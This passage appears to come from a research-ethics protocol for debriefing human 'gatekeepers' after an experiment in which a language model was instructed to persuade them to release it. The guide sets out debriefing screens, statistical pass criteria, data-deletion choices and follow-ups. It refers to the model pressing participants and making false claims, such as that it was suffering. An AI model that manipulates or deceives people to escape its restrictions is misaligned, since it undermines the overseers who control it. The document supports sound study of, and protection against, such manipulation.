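4. **Why it may still feel true (one minute).** "People often go on believing something after they learn that it was false, because they have found their own reasons for it. Did any of your reasons come from the model?"
5. **How you feel (one minute).** The gatekeeper rates their distress from 0 to 10 and can ask to talk with Evans that day. The screen also explains that the laboratory, not the gatekeeper, is responsible for the pressure.
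6. **Questions (90 seconds).** The gatekeeper answers three questions about the explanation and repeats the opinion ratings from before the session.
7. **Your data (one minute).** The gatekeeper chooses what the laboratory may keep, and receives a contact address and the follow-up dates.

A program can draft the corrections while the gatekeeper reads the first two screens, but a staff member should check them before they appear. If the program misses something, the laboratory can send a further correction later. The laboratory should be careful with anything the model claimed about itself, such as that it was suffering. Nobody can settle that question in a debriefing, but staff can truthfully say that the model was instructed to win its release, so its claim is not good evidence. The laboratory should also use the debriefing to give the lesson on resisting manipulation that it left out of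 the briefing.

The second step is much shorter for gatekeepers who represent security staff, because they already knew that the model was trying to get out. The other steps still apply.

### How to tell whether it worked

The laboratory should decide in advance what counts as a successful debriefing. Understanding is the easiest part to test. When asked, at least 95% of gatekeepers should correctly say that the button did nothing, that the laboratory gave the model its instructions and that they can have their data deleted. Anyone who gets an answer wrong should see the explanation again.

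The best benchmark for beliefs is the group that only chatted. Suppose everyone rates the statement "An AI model like this one should stay restricted" from 0 to 100, once before the session and once after the debriefing. If the debriefing undid the model's influence, the two groups' ratings should have changed by about the same amount. This test doesn't require the laboratory to decide how restricted AI should be. If a difference remains, the laboratory should check whether it comes from false claims or sound arguments before calling the debriefing a failure.

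The laboratory should pass the debriefing only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −8 and +8 points. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small or noisy trial can easily miss a real difference. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation and 140 people per group, the margin of error is 1.645 × 24 × √(2 ÷ 140) ≈ 4.7 points. A debriefing that worked perfectly would pass about three times in four. Eight points is a loose standard, but a stricter one would need more people.

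The laboratory should also contact everyone who rates their distress at 7 or more after the debriefing, or whose opinion is still more than 20 points from where it started. Some people whose opinion has changed will be happy with the new one, and the laboratory should not try to change it back. It should also ask participants, "Knowing what you know now, would you take part again?" If more than one in ten say no, it should pause recruitment and find out why.

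### Deleting data after the truth is out

People who agreed to a study without knowing its purpose learn only at the debriefing what their data will show, so the laboratory should then ask them directly whether it may keep the data, instead of just giving them an email address. The debriefing screen can offer three equally prominent choices: keep everything, delete the messages but keep the button press and ratings, or delete everything. The choice does not affect payment. Gatekeepers should have 30 days to change their minds, because someone who has just given in may be too embarrassed to think clearly, or too eager to please.

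Deletions can distort the result. Suppose 21 of the 140 people facing the persuasive model release it, which is 15%, and four of those 21 and one other person then ask the laboratory to delete all their data. The remaining data show 17 releases among 135 people, or 13%. The laboratory no longer knows what those five people did, but if it keeps a count of deletions, it can report that the true rate lies between 12% and 16%. This uncertainty is small enough to accept in order to honour the offer of deletion.

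### Follow-up dates

For a session on 11 January 2027, the laboratory could schedule three follow-ups:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13 January | A short message repeats the main facts, adds any missed corrections, and asks about distress and sleep |
| 11 February | Gatekeepers repeat the opinion ratings and have a last chance to delete their data |
| 12 July | Gatekeepers repeat the ratings once more, and the laboratory then deletes the file that links participants' numbers to their accounts |

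The consent form should mention these dates, and the laboratory should pay participants for the time they take. Participants must be able to refuse further messages, since reminders of an unpleasant session can be upsetting. The July survey is mainly for finding individuals who are still troubled. If gatekeepers return at the same rate as participants in the policy studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 190 will answer, and the 95% margin of error will be nearly 7 points, which is too large to detect a lasting average effect of 2 points.

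People who don't reply may include those who are most upset. The laboratory should send only one reminder, through the recruitment platform, and report how many people in each group did not reply.

### People who leave early

A gatekeeper who leaves after 20 minutes has read most of the model's messages but may get none of the corrections. The "Leave the study" button should therefore open a single screen that takes less than a minute to read. It should say that pressing the button released nothing, that the laboratory had told the model to seek release, that some of the model's claims may have been false and that the gatekeeper will receive the full fee. The longer debriefing comes after that and should be optional, because a compulsory one would keep the gatekeeper in the study for another ten minutes.

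Some people will just close the browser. If 5% of the 280 gatekeepers do, that is 14 people. The laboratory should send them the one-minute version through the platform within a day, with links to the full debriefing and the data choices. It should assume that anyone who left during a hostile exchange may be distressed, and Evans should write to them first.

### People who never knew

If someone did not know about the study, the debriefing has to begin by telling them that it happened. A guard tested on duty should hear this privately, from someone outside their chain of command, before the end of the shift if possible. The laboratory may worry that the guard will warn colleagues. It can ask the guard to keep the details private for a few days, but it shouldn't leave someone believing for weeks that they let a real model out or stopped one.

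The guard should be able to withdraw their data before anyone analyses it. This choice matters more here than in the volunteer trial because the guard has had no earlier choice about that session. If many guards withdraw their data, the laboratory loses its result, a risk it should have accepted when it decided not to ask them first.

On a public forum, researchers should privately message everyone who replied to one of their accounts, rather than leave the moderators to break the news as the Zurich team did. They also need to reach people who read the comments without replying. Attaching a correction to each comment would do this better than deleting the comment, because a reader who remembers an invented story might come back and see the correction. Some users will have closed their accounts and will never find out.

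Researchers sometimes argue that telling participants they were deceived would only upset people who would otherwise have noticed nothing. That could justify silence about a trivial deception, but not if a participant confided in an invented person or changed their mind because of invented evidence, since they may still trust that person or evidence. Before the study begins, an ethics committee should decide whether participants will be told, because researchers who have already deceived people have an interest in concluding that those people are better off not knowing.
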